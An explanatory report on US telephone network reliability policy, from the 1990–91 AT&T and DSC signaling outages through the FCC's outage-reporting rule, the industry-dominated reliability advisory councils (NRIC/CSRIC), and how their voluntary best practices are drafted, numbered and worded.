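# Voluntary best practices and binding rules in telecom reliability

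## What happened in 1990 and 1991, and why did the FCC set up a reliability council?

American telephone companies have both mandates and best practices for keeping their networks running. A mandate is a legal duty set by Congress or by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone, radio, cable and satellite communications, and a company that breaches it can face a penalty. A best practice is a numbered recommendation, adopted by an industry advisory council, that companies may choose whether to follow. The FCC set up the first such council in response to a series of telephone failures in 1990 and 1991. By 2004 the list had more than seven hundred practices, as the FCC noted in *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004). Governments now face the same choice between voluntary commitments and legal duties for the companies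 that train the most capable AI models, and the telephone industry has three decades of experience with both.

### Carriers, switches and signaling

A carrier is a company that runs a telephone or data network and sells service on it. AT&T dominated American telephone service until 1984, when it gave up its local companies under a court-approved plan. Regional carriers such as Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic then ran local service, while AT&T competed with MCI and Sprint for long-distance calls.

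A call travels by cable from the customer's telephone to a switch, a computer that connects it to another line or passes it to another switch. Before connecting the call, the network has to find a free path and check that the far end can take it, a process called signaling. Noll (1992) explains in *Network Security and Reliability* that older networks signaled over the same circuits that carried voices, so a caller tied up a costly long-distance line before anyone had picked up. Carriers then began to move signaling onto a separate data network, which carries short messages that control the switches. The American standard for these messages, Signaling System 7 (SS7), made calls connect faster and allowed new services such as caller ID.

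It also made a new kind of failure possible. Engineers install the important parts of a network in pairs to protect against broken hardware, but Noll points out that both parts usually run the same program, so one programming error can stop both. Carriers load that program into switches across the country, and the signaling network connects them. Unlike a cut cable, which affects the people who depend on it, a message that triggers a fault in one switch can go on to trigger it in the next.

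In *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described how quickly carriers had come to depend on the new equipment. In 1980 the major local companies used computers to switch calls in 26 percent of their switching offices, and they expected to reach 94 percent by 1994. Local carriers had also laid over 3 million miles of fibre by the end of 1990, up from half a million in 1986, which pushed more traffic through fewer channels. In a report that Noll dates to 1989, a committee of the National Academies had already warned that a serious threat to the communications infrastructure was developing.

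### The AT&T collapse of 15 January 1990

AT&T's long-distance network ran on 114 large switches. In mid-December 1989, the company loaded new software into all of them to help a switch reach a backup signaling network faster if the main one had trouble. AT&T's engineers had tested the software in the laboratory, and it ran for a month without problems. The company later described what then went wrong in a technical statement, which Kemp (1990) reposted online as *AT&T Crash Statement*.

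1. At about 2:30 p.m. a switch in New York City developed a minor hardware fault and paused for four to six seconds to recover, as its designers intended. It asked the connected switches to hold their calls, and they marked it as out of service.
2. The New York switch recovered and began sending out new calls. A neighbouring switch took the first of these as the sign that New York was back, and its signaling processor started to update its record of which switches were working.
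3. The new software left that processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. Two call messages from New York, arriving within a hundredth of a second of each other, damaged its data, and it went out of service to restart.
4. A duplicate processor took over. A second pair of closely spaced messages disabled that one as well, and the neighbouring switch lost its link to the signaling network.
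5. The neighbour recovered in its turn, sent out its own backlog of calls in quick succession, and did to other switches what New York had done to it.

Burke (1995), in the student paper *All Circuits are Busy Now*, traces the flaw to one misplaced "break" command, which made the program skip the whole block of code that should have handled the incoming message. The next routine then overwrote data that the processor needed. Error-correction software detected the damage and reset the machine. Every part of the system designed to contain faults worked, in a sense, but the resets spread the failure from switch to switch.

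AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which failed. They finally stabilized the network by suspending signaling traffic on the backup links, which cut the number of messages reaching the processors, and cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. For much of those nine hours, about half of the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed, as Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*. Burke puts the total at more than 50 million blocked calls. The total could have been higher, but the day was a public holiday and traffic was light. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (1990), AT&T's chairman also admitted that in the early hours operators had refused to give customers the numbers for reaching rival long-distance networks.

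### The failures of 1991

The next set of failures hit local service. They began in signal transfer points, which pass SS7 messages between switches. Pacific Bell and Bell Atlantic had bought theirs from DSC Communications of Plano, Texas. Los Angeles lost service on 10 June 1991. On 26 June, 5 million Bell Atlantic customers in and around Washington, D.C. lost service for eight hours, and 3 million Pacific Bell customers around Los Angeles lost it for three. On 1 July, a million customers in Pittsburgh lost service for six hours and 2.4 million in San Francisco for four minutes. Pittsburgh's service failed again the next day. These figures come from a report by DSC and Bell Communications Research, which Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) summarised. The 12 million in the headline counts the Pittsburgh customers twice. Time magazine gave a higher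 figure, 6.3 million, for the eastern failure of 26 June.

DSC's vice president, Frank Perpiglia, told a House subcommittee on 9 July that the company had released a software change without the usual four months of testing because the change seemed too small to need it. The fault was three wrong binary digits. *To Test or Not to Test the Software*, a teaching case by Zubairi, reprints much of the Washington Post's account of this testimony. In November, DSC and Bell Communications Research reported that a programmer had typed a 6 instead of a D. The two explanations are consistent if the line was in hexadecimal code, where D is 1101 and 6 is 0110, which differ in three digits.

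A signal transfer point should route calls around minor failures. The flaw made DSC's machines respond to minor failures by flooding the network with erroneous messages, which crowded out the messages that set up calls. As in AT&T's failure, a routine for handling small faults caused a very large one, though the mechanism was different.

Other failures that year were unrelated to signaling. The customer counts in the table come from the University of Kansas' *Reliability*, an undated course page that cites no sources. Its figure of 10 million homes for the eastern failure of 26 June is well above those in reports from the time, so its numbers are best treated as upper estimates.

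| Date (1991) | Cause | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Fibre cut, New York area | 6 million homes without long-distance service; two commodity exchanges shut |
| 26 June | Switch failure, South Carolina | 150,000 homes |
| 17 September | Power failure at an AT&T switching office, New York | 2 million homes without long-distance service; 1,174 flights cancelled or delayed, according to GAO |
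| 23 September | Fibre cut, Miami | No count given; Miami's airport closed |

The September failure in New York was the most embarrassing of these, because AT&T had the equipment to prevent it. The Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations* reports that the company switched its Lower Manhattan office from the public electricity supply to its own generators at 10 a.m. because of hot weather. The generators failed to start, so the office ran on a battery with about six hours of charge, and nobody acted on the alarms that went off. Operators discovered the problem at 4:30 p.m., when they tried to switch back to public power, and the battery ran out before they could fix it. Air traffic controllers lost the telephone links to their radar, which stranded two FCC commissioners, including the chairman, at New York airports. AT&T later told the FCC that the failure happened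 because its staff had not followed existing procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*.

GAO asked the largest carriers for every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. They listed 1,006, affecting 69.3 million customers. Software caused a fifth of the outages but accounted for more than half of the customers affected. A single software failure in 1990, which GAO does not name but which was very probably the January collapse, affected 21.7 million. Even without it, the number of customers affected by software faults rose from 3.2 million in 1990 to 12.1 million in 1991. Over a longer run, however, Kuhn (1997) found that software errors caused only 2 percent of downtime in the US telephone network, while overloads caused 44 percent. Software failures got Congress's attention, but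 a programme aimed only at them would have missed most of the downtime.

### Congress and the FCC respond

FCC investigators told a House subcommittee in the summer of 1991 that better communication between carriers could have prevented or at least limited the June and July failures. Key staff at Bell Atlantic did not know about Pacific Bell's 10 June failure when their own network went down more than two weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information* reported this finding and another, that there was virtually no evidence that the telephone system as a whole had become less reliable.

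The FCC was not in a strong position to make that second judgment. GAO found that the agency had played a very limited role in reliability before 1990 and had little information on outages before its reporting rule took effect. GAO's figures suggest the opposite. Between April and September of 1990 there were 24 outages large enough to meet the FCC's later definition, compared with 43 in the same months of 1991 and 54 in 1992. Carriers supplied the 1990 and 1991 figures from memory and records but were legally required to report outages in 1992, so some of the rise may be due to better counting.

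Congress blamed the FCC as well as the carriers. The House Committee on Government Operations examined the FCC's efforts to keep the network reliable in a report titled *Asleep at the Switch?* (1991). The record of its hearings on 10 July and 2 October 1991 was published as *Asleep at the switch?* (1994). Edward Markey, who chaired the House subcommittee on telecommunications, wanted a law that would give the FCC power to make carriers cooperate. His subcommittee's hearings, published as *Telephone network reliability* (1992), ran from October 1991 to May 1992 and covered H.R. 4789, a bill to amend the Communications Act.

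By then the FCC had already begun work on a reporting rule, which it proposed in September 1991 in *Amendment of Part 63 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Notification* (1991) and adopted on 13 February 1992. From 6 April 1992, local and long-distance carriers had to tell the FCC about any outage that lasted 30 minutes or more and potentially affected at least 50,000 customers. They had to give first notice within 90 minutes of the outage's start and file a full written report within 30 days. By GAO's count, the rule would have covered only 121 of the 1,006 outages in 1990 and 1991, but those 121 accounted for more than two-thirds of the customers affected.

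In December 1991, after proposing the rule but before adopting it, the FCC also created the Network Reliability Council, a federal advisory committee that would recommend ways to prevent outages or limit their effects. Its more than thirty members included the chief executives of most major telephone companies, as well as equipment makers, large users, consumer representatives and state regulators. The Council could only make recommendations, and these were the first best practices.

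### Why the FCC compelled reports but not prevention

The failures themselves were the main argument for reporting. Carriers had not warned one another, and competition gave them reasons not to. Berge Ayvazian, an analyst at the Yankee Group, told the Los Angeles Times in September 1991 that AT&T did not want to make its competitors' networks more reliable by backing them up. A carrier that publishes an account of its own mistake embarrasses itself and helps its rivals, so few will do it unprompted. Between 1999 and 2003, the FCC tried voluntary reporting with wireless and other companies that its reporting rule did not cover. Fewer than three dozen signed up, and most of their reports left critical fields blank.

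A rule to prevent outages was harder to write. The causes ranged from a faulty line of code to a digger and a failed generator, and the FCC had almost no data to help it decide what to require. The obvious rules might not have worked either. AT&T had tested its software update before the 1990 collapse and had installed backup power before the New York outage, so requiring those steps would not have prevented either failure.

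James Spurlock, an official in the FCC's common carrier division, said after the September failure that Congress would have to impose any further duty on carriers to cooperate. The FCC's chairman, Alfred Sikes, had little reason to seek new powers, because he thought the network was fundamentally sound and the failures were probably "inadvertent side effects of continuing progress".

However, the same record provides a fair case for mandates. DSC skipped its own testing procedure, and AT&T staff did not follow the company's procedure for power transfers. If a company does not follow its own rules, outside recommendations may not change much, but a penalty might. William Davidson, a business professor at the University of Southern California, argued that carriers had so much spare capacity between them that one carrier's breakdown need not inconvenience anyone, and he called for new regulations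 and standards on backup.

The FCC built a compromise in which compulsory outage reports support voluntary best practices. Carriers report the root cause of each large outage. The Council and other industry bodies study the reports and write or revise practices to match, and later reports show whether the practices work. The FCC explained this reasoning most fully in 2004, when it described the practices as "encouraged, but not required". It had already strengthened the link between reports and practices ten years earlier. Under the changes it announced in *Telephone Service Outage Reporting Requirements Strengthened* (1994), a carrier had to list the practices relevant to each outage it reported and assess how effective they were. The FCC meant to use the answers to see whether carriers were adopting the practices. A carrier could still ignore a practice, but the reports were public at the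 time, so after a serious failure it might have to discuss that practice where its customers and competitors could read about it.

### The 1993 report

The Council published its findings on 10 June 1993 as *Network Reliability: A Report to the Nation*, a collection of technical papers with recommendations for carriers, manufacturers and the FCC. A working group of the next Council, the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), considered the first Council reactive, which is fair given how it came about. The first Council's recommendations led to a standing body, the Network Reliability Steering Committee, which analyses outage reports and circulates them among carriers almost as soon as they arrive. The Steering Committee belongs to the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards organisation.

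ATIS still maintains the practices. Its *NRSC Best Practice Tutorial* cautions that they are not mandatory and do not apply to every situation or type of company, and that each company should evaluate them and adopt those it considers appropriate. One practice the FCC has cited is for operators to keep physically separate duplicates of critical resources such as power supplies and signaling links. This is ordinary engineering for AT&T, but a small rural carrier could have to build a second route at a cost its few customers would struggle to cover.

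## Who sits on the advisory councils, and who sets their agenda?

The chairman of the FCC decides who sits on the reliability council and what it studies, but people from telecom companies and their trade associations lead most of the groups that draft its advice. The council began in 1992 as the Network Reliability Council, became the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council (NRIC), and is now the Communications Security, Reliability, and Interoperability Council (CSRIC). Its charters are numbered, and the numbering restarted when it became CSRIC. The current council is CSRIC X.

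### How the FCC creates a council

The FCC sets up a reliability council by choice, since no statute requires one. It does so under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 out of concern that advisory committees were multiplying without enough oversight. As GAO explained in *Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the FCC must first find that a committee serves the public interest. It then files a charter that sets out the committee's scope, duties, expected cost and number of meetings. The charter lapses after two years unless the FCC renews it.

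The FCC chairman appoints the members. ExecutiveGov reported that the FCC invited nominations for CSRIC X until 11 March 2026, and that the current chairman, Brendan Carr, chose six subjects for the council to study. Members are unpaid and serve at the chairman's discretion. An FCC employee, the designated federal officer, supervises the work. Under the FCC charter for CSRIC IX, this officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest.

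The full council must announce its meetings and open them to the public. The FCC (2026) scheduled the second meeting of CSRIC X for 23 September and planned to stream it online, with the working groups presenting their members and plans. Working groups can meet in private because they report to the council and not directly to the agency, so the public usually can't watch the debate over a report's wording. In a 2004 GAO survey of members of the FCC's seven advisory committees, 79 percent of respondents said that subcommittees did more work than the full committee. The council must consider a group's draft and can change it before voting in public on whether to send it to the chairman.

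A council can only advise, and the FCC has to go through its own rulemaking to make a recommendation binding. In 2004, only 54 percent of members were satisfied with how far the FCC took their advice into account when making policy. GAO also found that the agency had no formal system for tracking what happened to recommendations.

### Balance and conflicts of interest

The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs, but it sets no quotas. Under the Act's regulations, agencies are to consider a cross-section of people who are directly affected, interested and qualified, which leaves a chairman wide discretion in choosing members. CSRIC had 22 members in mid-2019 and has 56 now.

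The rules on conflicts of interest depend on how the FCC appoints a member. A representative speaks for a company or other organisation, so the government expects that person to be partial. A special government employee gives a personal expert opinion and is supposed to be impartial. In 2004 the FCC appointed all members as representatives, which spared them the conflict-of-interest review that special government employees face. GAO found that 22 percent of the members who responded did not describe their advice as representing anyone, and most of these said they gave their own expert opinion. GAO recommended that the FCC decide and record what kind of advice it wanted from each member, and the FCC agreed.

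The rules for CSRIC X, which the FCC (2026) published in May, are stricter. The FCC's lawyers conduct an ethics review of every appointee, and all members must disclose their connections to companies the agency regulates. Special government employees must also file confidential financial reports and cannot be registered federal lobbyists. However, the FCC lists only one of the 56 members as a special government employee, so the lobbying ban does not cover the others, who represent organisations.

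### The councils since 1992

Each chairman has used the charter, or the tasks given out under it, to point the council at the worries of the time.

| Council | Charter began | Event or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Network Reliability Council | January 1992 | Telephone outages of 1990 and 1991 |
| Second to fifth councils | 1994 to 2000 | Connections between competing networks; the Year 2000 computer date change |
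| NRIC VI | January 2002 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| NRIC VII | December 2003 | Emergency calls, homeland security and broadband |
| CSRIC I and II | 2007 and 2009 | Security joins the council's name |
| CSRIC III | March 2011 | Cybersecurity formally joins its mission |
| CSRIC IV | March 2013 | Cybersecurity practices; better-aimed emergency alerts |
| CSRIC V | March 2015 | Weaknesses in SS7 and other older systems |
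| CSRIC VI | 2017 | Weaknesses in Diameter, the 4G successor to SS7; internet-based 911 |
| CSRIC VII and VIII | 2019 and 2021 | Security of 5G mobile networks |
| CSRIC IX | March 2024 | Artificial intelligence, 5G and software supply chains |
| CSRIC X | March 2026 | Undersea cables, SIM farms, persistent hackers and ransomware |

The choice of subject strongly affects which best practices the industry gets. Michael Powell, then the FCC's chairman, gave NRIC VI its homeland security focus, and by March 2003 the council had submitted 478 best practices for adoption, according to NRIC (2003). All of them covered physical security, cybersecurity, disaster recovery or public safety. The chairman can also ask for less work. Under Ajit Pai, CSRIC VI had fewer than a third as many working groups as the council before it.

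The CSRIC IX charter, as amended by the FCC in February 2025, listed five subjects, one of which was artificial intelligence. The FCC did not include AI in its description of CSRIC X's mission or in the six tasks it assigned to that council.

The councils' stated purpose has changed too. The FCC's *Charter of the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council*, written for NRIC VI, defined the council's purpose as letting "telecommunications industry leaders" make recommendations to both the FCC and their own industry, whereas CSRIC's purpose is to advise the FCC on what the FCC can do. The older charter also estimated that the work would take twelve staff years from the private sector and other government bodies combined, and three from the FCC.

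### Who sits on CSRIC X

The table sorts the two co-chairs and 54 other members by the organisation the FCC lists for them.

| Type | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 7 | AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile, Verizon |
| Equipment, software and security companies | 17 | Ericsson, Nokia, Apple, Google, Palo Alto Networks |
| Electric utility | 1 | Southern Company |
| Trade and industry associations | 12 | CTIA (mobile carriers), USTelecom, ATIS |
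| Federal and state government | 7 | Department of Justice, an association of state utility regulators |
| Public safety | 6 | Fire chiefs, 911 centres, a sheriff's office |
| Disability | 4 | Communication Service for the Deaf |
| Independent experts | 2 | One research fellow, one special government employee |

Industry members, shown in the first four rows, hold 37 of the 56 seats, or 66 percent. One of the four disability members works for Aira, a company that sells assistance to blind people. Counting that seat as industry raises the share to 68 percent. The list includes nobody from a university and no obvious consumer group apart from the disability organisations.

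GAO's survey allows a rough comparison with NRIC VII, which had 55 members. The FCC had approached the firms it wanted on the council and asked for their chief executives. Of the 37 members who responded to the survey, one worked for a trade union, one for a trade association and one for a state or local government. The other 34 worked for private businesses or the federal government. Only 13 federal employees responded across all seven of the FCC's committees, so at least 21 of the 34 worked for businesses. None of the 37 worked for a university or a nonprofit group. CSRIC X is broader, mainly because it has disability and public safety members.

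Carr also appointed two people to lead each working group.

| Task | Co-chairs' organisations |
|---|---|
| National security risks in the market for dark fibre (cable that is installed but not in use) | Southern Company; Lumen |
| Security of submarine cables | Amazon Web Services; Ciena |
| SIM farms (banks of SIM cards that criminals use to send calls and texts in bulk) | Palindrome Technologies; CTIA |
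| "Sunny day" outages (those without a storm or other disaster) | Nebraska Public Service Commission; Rural Wireless Association |
| Pictures and video in 911 calls, and access to 911 for disabled people | NENA, the 911 association; T-Mobile |
| Network security against persistent hackers and ransomware | Ericsson; Verizon |

Ten of the twelve co-chairs come from industry, and none is a federal employee. Four of the groups have only industry co-chairs, including the three most clearly related to national security.

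### The charge of industry dominance

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, made the fullest case against the council in its 2019 report *Industry Influence on an FCC Advisory Panel*. POGO checked the affiliations of 183 people who had served on the council since March 2011 and found that 124 of them, or 68 percent, represented industry. Industry representatives had chaired or co-chaired more than 80 percent of the working groups. Former FCC staff told POGO that the council's reports tended to favour inaction and carried great weight at the FCC because the agency's own experts had not kept up with new technology. Several people familiar with the process said that the full council often rubber-stamped what the working groups submitted.

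Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal raised these findings in a letter to Pai (U.S. Congress, 2019). They called the arrangement "the very definition of regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies had come to control the regulator. They asked how a council whose 22 members included 15 from industry and one from civil society could meet the legal requirement for balance.

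Pai replied (FCC, 2020) that the council handles complex technical questions and that the people qualified to answer them often work in the private sector. He added that broadcasters, carriers, equipment makers and software vendors have different interests, so there is "rarely, if ever, a uniform 'private sector' position". One committee chairman had defended the system to GAO in 2004, saying that FCC staff lacked his committee's expertise and that the agency could not afford to hire it. Tom Wheeler, Pai's predecessor, told POGO that he had asked industry whom to appoint because he needed companies to take part.

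The argument from expertise is a good one on technical questions. A carrier knows how its own network is built and which changes would break it, and an outsider would have to ask. The membership of CSRIC X gives the argument some support, since only six of the 37 industry members have policy, regulatory or government affairs in their job titles, and most of the rest have technical or operational jobs. But knowing how to fix a network does not qualify anyone to decide whether the fix should be compulsory. Carriers and their suppliers have an obvious common interest in that decision, so Pai's point about competing interests is much weaker there.

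### Who wrote the signaling report

The best-documented case is the council's work on SS7, the signaling system behind the 1991 failures. By 2016 there was concern that outsiders could use SS7 to track phones and intercept calls and texts. A CSRIC V working group recommended voluntary practices in a March 2017 report. POGO's *How Industry Influence at the FCC Risks Our Digital Security* reconstructs the drafting from interviews and from emails that POGO obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

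Of the twenty members named in the report, fifteen came from the private sector and five from government, including four from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). None was an academic or consumer advocate. The co-chairs worked for Verisign and iconectiv, which supply services to networks. As lead editor, John Marinho of CTIA had the most control over the text. CTIA is a trade association that represents mobile carriers in Washington and does not run a network itself. Marinho now co-chairs the CSRIC X group on SIM farms.

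The emails record some of the DHS input that the group left out. In August 2016 the DHS experts objected to calling SS7 a "legacy" system because the word suggested that the danger would soon pass, but it stayed in. In September an FCC official pointed out that edits from DHS were missing from the draft, and Marinho replied that they had arrived too late and that he would include them in a later version. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the FCC in May 2018 that, according to DHS officials, the group had rejected "the vast majority" of their edits to the final report. In the same letter, quoted in Privacy SOS's *Is the FCC's coziness with Big Telecom making Americans vulnerable to hacking*, he described the group's members as mainly "wireless industry insiders with serious conflicts of interest". A month after the working group reported, DHS published its own assessment and suggested that the government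 might need new laws to examine the risks independently.

David Simpson, who ran the FCC's public safety bureau at the time, gave POGO an account that supports both sides. He said the group's technical experts had identified the main fixes within a couple of months and some large carriers had already installed them, as the council's defenders would predict. But he also said the group worked by consensus, which allowed members to delay the report until after a change of administration, and the new one was less inclined to regulate. Former FCC staff also said industry members had pushed for voluntary compliance. POGO campaigns for tighter rules on advisory committees and some of its sources were anonymous, so the claims about motive need more caution than the membership counts or the emails. CTIA told POGO that the industry was committed to security and worked closely with DHS and the FCC.

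According to Wyden, the DHS experts who had objected were not invited back when CSRIC VI returned to related problems. The new group's report listed one DHS representative, down from four in the earlier report. In a letter that the FCC (2018) released, Pai told Wyden that DHS officials took part in the council's work, which was true but left out the drop in numbers. He also wrote that the FCC's efforts on network security "primarily operate through" CSRIC. Pai was therefore relying mainly on the council for advice on this subject, and a biased report does more harm when an agency has little other advice to weigh against it.

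The council's work on emergency alerts, by contrast, led to a binding rule. CSRIC IV studied whether carriers could send alerts to phones in a more precise area. The FCC asked for public comment on the council's analysis, adopted a requirement in 2016, and tightened it in 2018 after further work by CSRIC V. The FCC used the council's technical advice but decided for itself what to require. Both councils had industry majorities, so membership alone does not explain why signaling security stayed voluntary. Wyden (2024) blamed the government for weak signaling security because it had never set minimum standards for carriers.

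## How is a best practice written and catalogued?

Most best practices are a single sentence stating that a type of organisation "should" do something. A typical example is practice 0532, on circuit diversity, under which network operators should check from time to time that circuits meant to take separate routes still do. Carriers often run two circuits to an important customer, such as a 911 centre, so that one still works if the other fails. This only helps if the two take different routes, because a digger that cuts a shared cable disconnects both.

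A carrier that built two separate routes may no longer have them. Carriers move circuits when they repair or rearrange their networks, and a circuit can easily end up on the same cable as its backup. In a small test, ATIS set up ten pairs of diverse circuits and found a year later that only four pairs were still physically diverse, as the FCC (2012) noted when it reminded carriers of the practice.

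### From outage report to draft

Many new practices draw on outage reports. In the same notice, the FCC described a failure in the system that tells 911 centres where a mobile caller is. The carrier had two separate entry points for the location data and two separate databases, but all physical paths from the entry points shared a single point of failure. The resulting outage affected 911 centres across a large region.

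ATIS wants each practice to address a class of problems rather than a one-time event, so drafters need a pattern across many outages, and sometimes there isn't one. ATIS's *NRSC* page gives an example from April 2017, when the steering committee set up a task force to find out why carriers were reporting more outages of internet-based calling. The task force found no single cause that anyone could act on, told the FCC so in 2018 and closed the investigation.

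If there is a pattern, an existing practice may already cover it. The councils have sometimes checked this for a whole sector at once. A wireless group under NRIC (2005) was chartered to review every practice written for the wireless industry and analyze the gaps. Its co-chairs worked for Sprint, a carrier, and Lucent, an equipment maker.

Drafters mostly collect what companies already do. Carlson (2002), in *Network Council to Urge New Practices*, reported that NRIC VI had spent several months surveying operators and had identified 450 procedures for protecting buildings and computer systems. Jeff Goldthorp, the FCC official who supervised the council, said the aim was to "have the cream rise to the top". By March 2003 the council had 306 practices for preventing physical and cyber attacks. If they all came from the 450 candidates, about two-thirds of the candidates were kept.

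ATIS's drafting guidelines also favour practices that have worked in a real network over those that are "just a good idea". Other companies then can't as easily dismiss a practice as unrealistic, because at least one company has shown it can be done. The drawback is that a best practice for a new threat has to wait until some company has dealt with that threat.

### Consensus and the vote

A working group has to agree on the text before it goes to the full council. The need for consensus gives a reluctant member considerable influence over the wording, and the easiest way to win that member over is often to soften the verb. The group can change "should" to "should consider", which ATIS accepts as part of the standard format, or add "as needed" at the end. The softer version may also be better engineering advice if the measure doesn't suit some networks, so readers can rarely tell from the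 wording alone why the group chose it.

The council then votes on the recommendations. In spring 2003, NRIC VI's working groups presented 162 of them at one quarterly meeting of the 56-member council, which endorsed them, according to Route Fifty's *Security best practices get the nod*. Several speakers said that companies would need money to improve their practices, but none recommended who should provide it. The council couldn't have seriously debated 162 recommendations in one meeting, so the working groups must have settled nearly all of the wording beforehand.

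### The number and the labels

ATIS and the FCC both publish the practices in searchable databases. Each practice has a three-part number, and ATIS explains the format in its tutorial. For example, the full number of the circuit-diversity practice in 2012 was 8-7-0532.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8 | The current or most recent council. The count continues from the seven NRICs, so 8 is the first CSRIC |
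| 7 | The council that last edited the practice, here NRIC VII |
| 0532 | The permanent identifier. Its first digit gives the subject: 0 to 4 for reliability (including 1 for disaster recovery and 3 for public safety), 5 for physical security, 8 for cybersecurity |

Only the last four digits reliably identify a practice. The FCC's 2012 notice uses both 7-7-0566 and 8-7-0566 for the same practice. The first number is also often out of date. It was still 8 when the third CSRIC was sitting. In 2020, when the seventh was sitting, it was 12, which stood for the fifth.

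The FCC's *CSRIC Best Practices* dataset can also be searched by network type, industry role, keyword and priority. The network types are cable, internet and data, satellite, wireless and wireline. The industry role identifies who should act:

- a service provider, which sells a communications service;
- a network operator, which runs the network and is often the same company;
- an equipment supplier;
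- a property manager, who looks after a building that houses equipment;
- a government body or a public safety organisation, such as a 911 centre.

The council that writes a practice doesn't necessarily choose these labels. After a CSRIC III working group produced a set of practices, ATIS wrote a letter recommending the network types, roles, keywords and priority levels for them.

Each practice has one of three priority levels. A practice is Critical if, for example, it significantly reduces the chance of a catastrophic failure or stops a failure from spreading to neighbouring areas, as the AT&T failure did in 1990. A practice can qualify for the second level, Highly Important, if it makes an emergency call more likely to reach the right 911 centre. The third level, Important, includes "common sense" practices that companies generally adopt anyway. A company could therefore follow many practices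 while doing little that it wouldn't have done unprompted.

One public copy of the FCC's dataset has 1,129 entries, of which 191 are rated Critical, 350 Highly Important and 465 Important. The other 123 have no priority level. Network operators are among the responsible parties in 946 entries, equipment suppliers in 404, and government bodies in only 60.

### What three entries leave open

The FCC reprinted three practices in its 2012 notice because it thought they could help prevent the kind of 911 failures it had been seeing. The practices differ greatly in how much they commit a company to do.

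| Practice | Main wording | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0532 | A network operator "should periodically audit the physical and logical diversity called for by network design", then take "appropriate measures as needed" | How often to audit, and what to do if the circuits are no longer diverse |
| 0566 | Network operators and service providers "should consider" putting 911 circuits on "diverse interoffice transport facilities" and keeping them there | Whether to do it at all, and by which method |
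| 0575 | Network operators and service providers "should deploy" caller-location systems "in a redundant, geographically diverse fashion" | How far apart to put the two systems |

In practice 0532, "physical" diversity refers to the cables and buildings a circuit passes through, and "logical" diversity to the way the network assigns and routes traffic. "Periodically" could mean every month or every five years. ATIS's experiment suggests even two years would be too long, since six of the ten pairs had failed within one year. The phrase "called for by network design" matters even more because it makes the company's own plan the standard, so a carrier that never planned separate routes to a 911 centre has nothing to audit there.

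Practice 0566 could fill that gap, since it covers having separate routes in the first place. But a carrier can follow it just by considering them. If its engineers discuss a second route and reject it as too expensive, they have done what the practice recommends.

Practice 0575 is much firmer. It calls for two identical databases in different places, which an inspector could check quickly. However, the carrier in the FCC's example already had two diverse databases and still had an outage because the paths to them shared a weak point. ATIS wants each practice to contain a single idea, which keeps the entries short and easy to search, but a company can then follow one practice exactly and remain exposed because it neglected another.

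Wording can vary in firmness even between practices on nearly the same subject. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2020) summarizes practice 0559 as advising that companies "should consider validating upgrades, new procedures, and commands in a lab" or similar setting before using them in the field. This is gentle advice given the damage that DSC's undertested software change did in 1991. Practice 8035, from the cybersecurity series, omits the word "consider". Under it, companies should have a software patch policy that includes steps to "appropriately test" all patches before release. Different groups probably wrote the two practices, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

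### Later changes

The councils revise practices as networks and responsibilities change. By 2020, practice 0532 had become 12-9-0532, which means that CSRIC II was the last council to edit it. In the FCC's summary that year, the practice applied to service providers and public safety organisations as well as network operators. It also covered "provider diversity", or not relying on a single company for both circuits. The summary still described the audit only as periodic, though the exact wording of the entry may differ.

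Between councils, the steering committee's Best Practices Subcommittee, co-chaired by employees of Verizon and AT&T, develops and maintains the practices. The steering committee also turns practices into checklists for particular emergencies. ATIS compiled one for pandemics in 2009, added to it after the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, then restructured it and wrote new practices in response to COVID-19. The FCC's copy of the database changes less often. In June 2025, the government's data catalogue listed it as last modified in December 2022.

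### How the list grew

ATIS counts over 800 practices from the NRICs, which met from 1992 to 2005, and over 200 more since the FCC chartered CSRIC in 2007, so growth has slowed sharply. Many of the NRIC practices come from NRIC VI, which was chartered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NRIC broke down the 478 practices it had by March 2003 as follows:

| Subject | Prevention | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
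| Physical security | 200 | 49 |
| Cybersecurity | 106 | 45 |

The remaining 78 covered disaster recovery (68) and public safety (10). The two restoration figures and the disaster recovery figure total 162, the number of recommendations at the spring meeting, so the council seems to have dealt with prevention before recovery. The subjects ranged from fuel tanks for backup generators to how a company should respond when it discovers someone stealing its service.

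The final total is less certain. Converge Digest reported after the council's last meeting that the cybersecurity group had identified over 200 practices for restoring service, more than four times the March figure. That is hard to reconcile with the council chairman's statement in the spring that the 162 recommendations completed the set. Even using the lower count, NRIC VI accounts for more than half of the NRIC total if most of its practices were new.

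### What the style makes easy and what it makes hard

The loose wording lets very different companies share one list. In the public copy of the dataset, 1,020 of the 1,129 entries apply to internet and data networks, and 776 apply to satellite networks, the least common type. A satellite operator and a rural telephone company have little equipment in common, but both can audit their backup routes. If practice 0532 had specified the number of routes or the distance between them, the drafters would have had to write a separate version for each kind of network or exclude some companies.

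Loose wording also makes agreement easier. A carrier can support a practice in a working group without committing to spend anything, which helps explain how NRIC VI produced several hundred practices in little more than a year.

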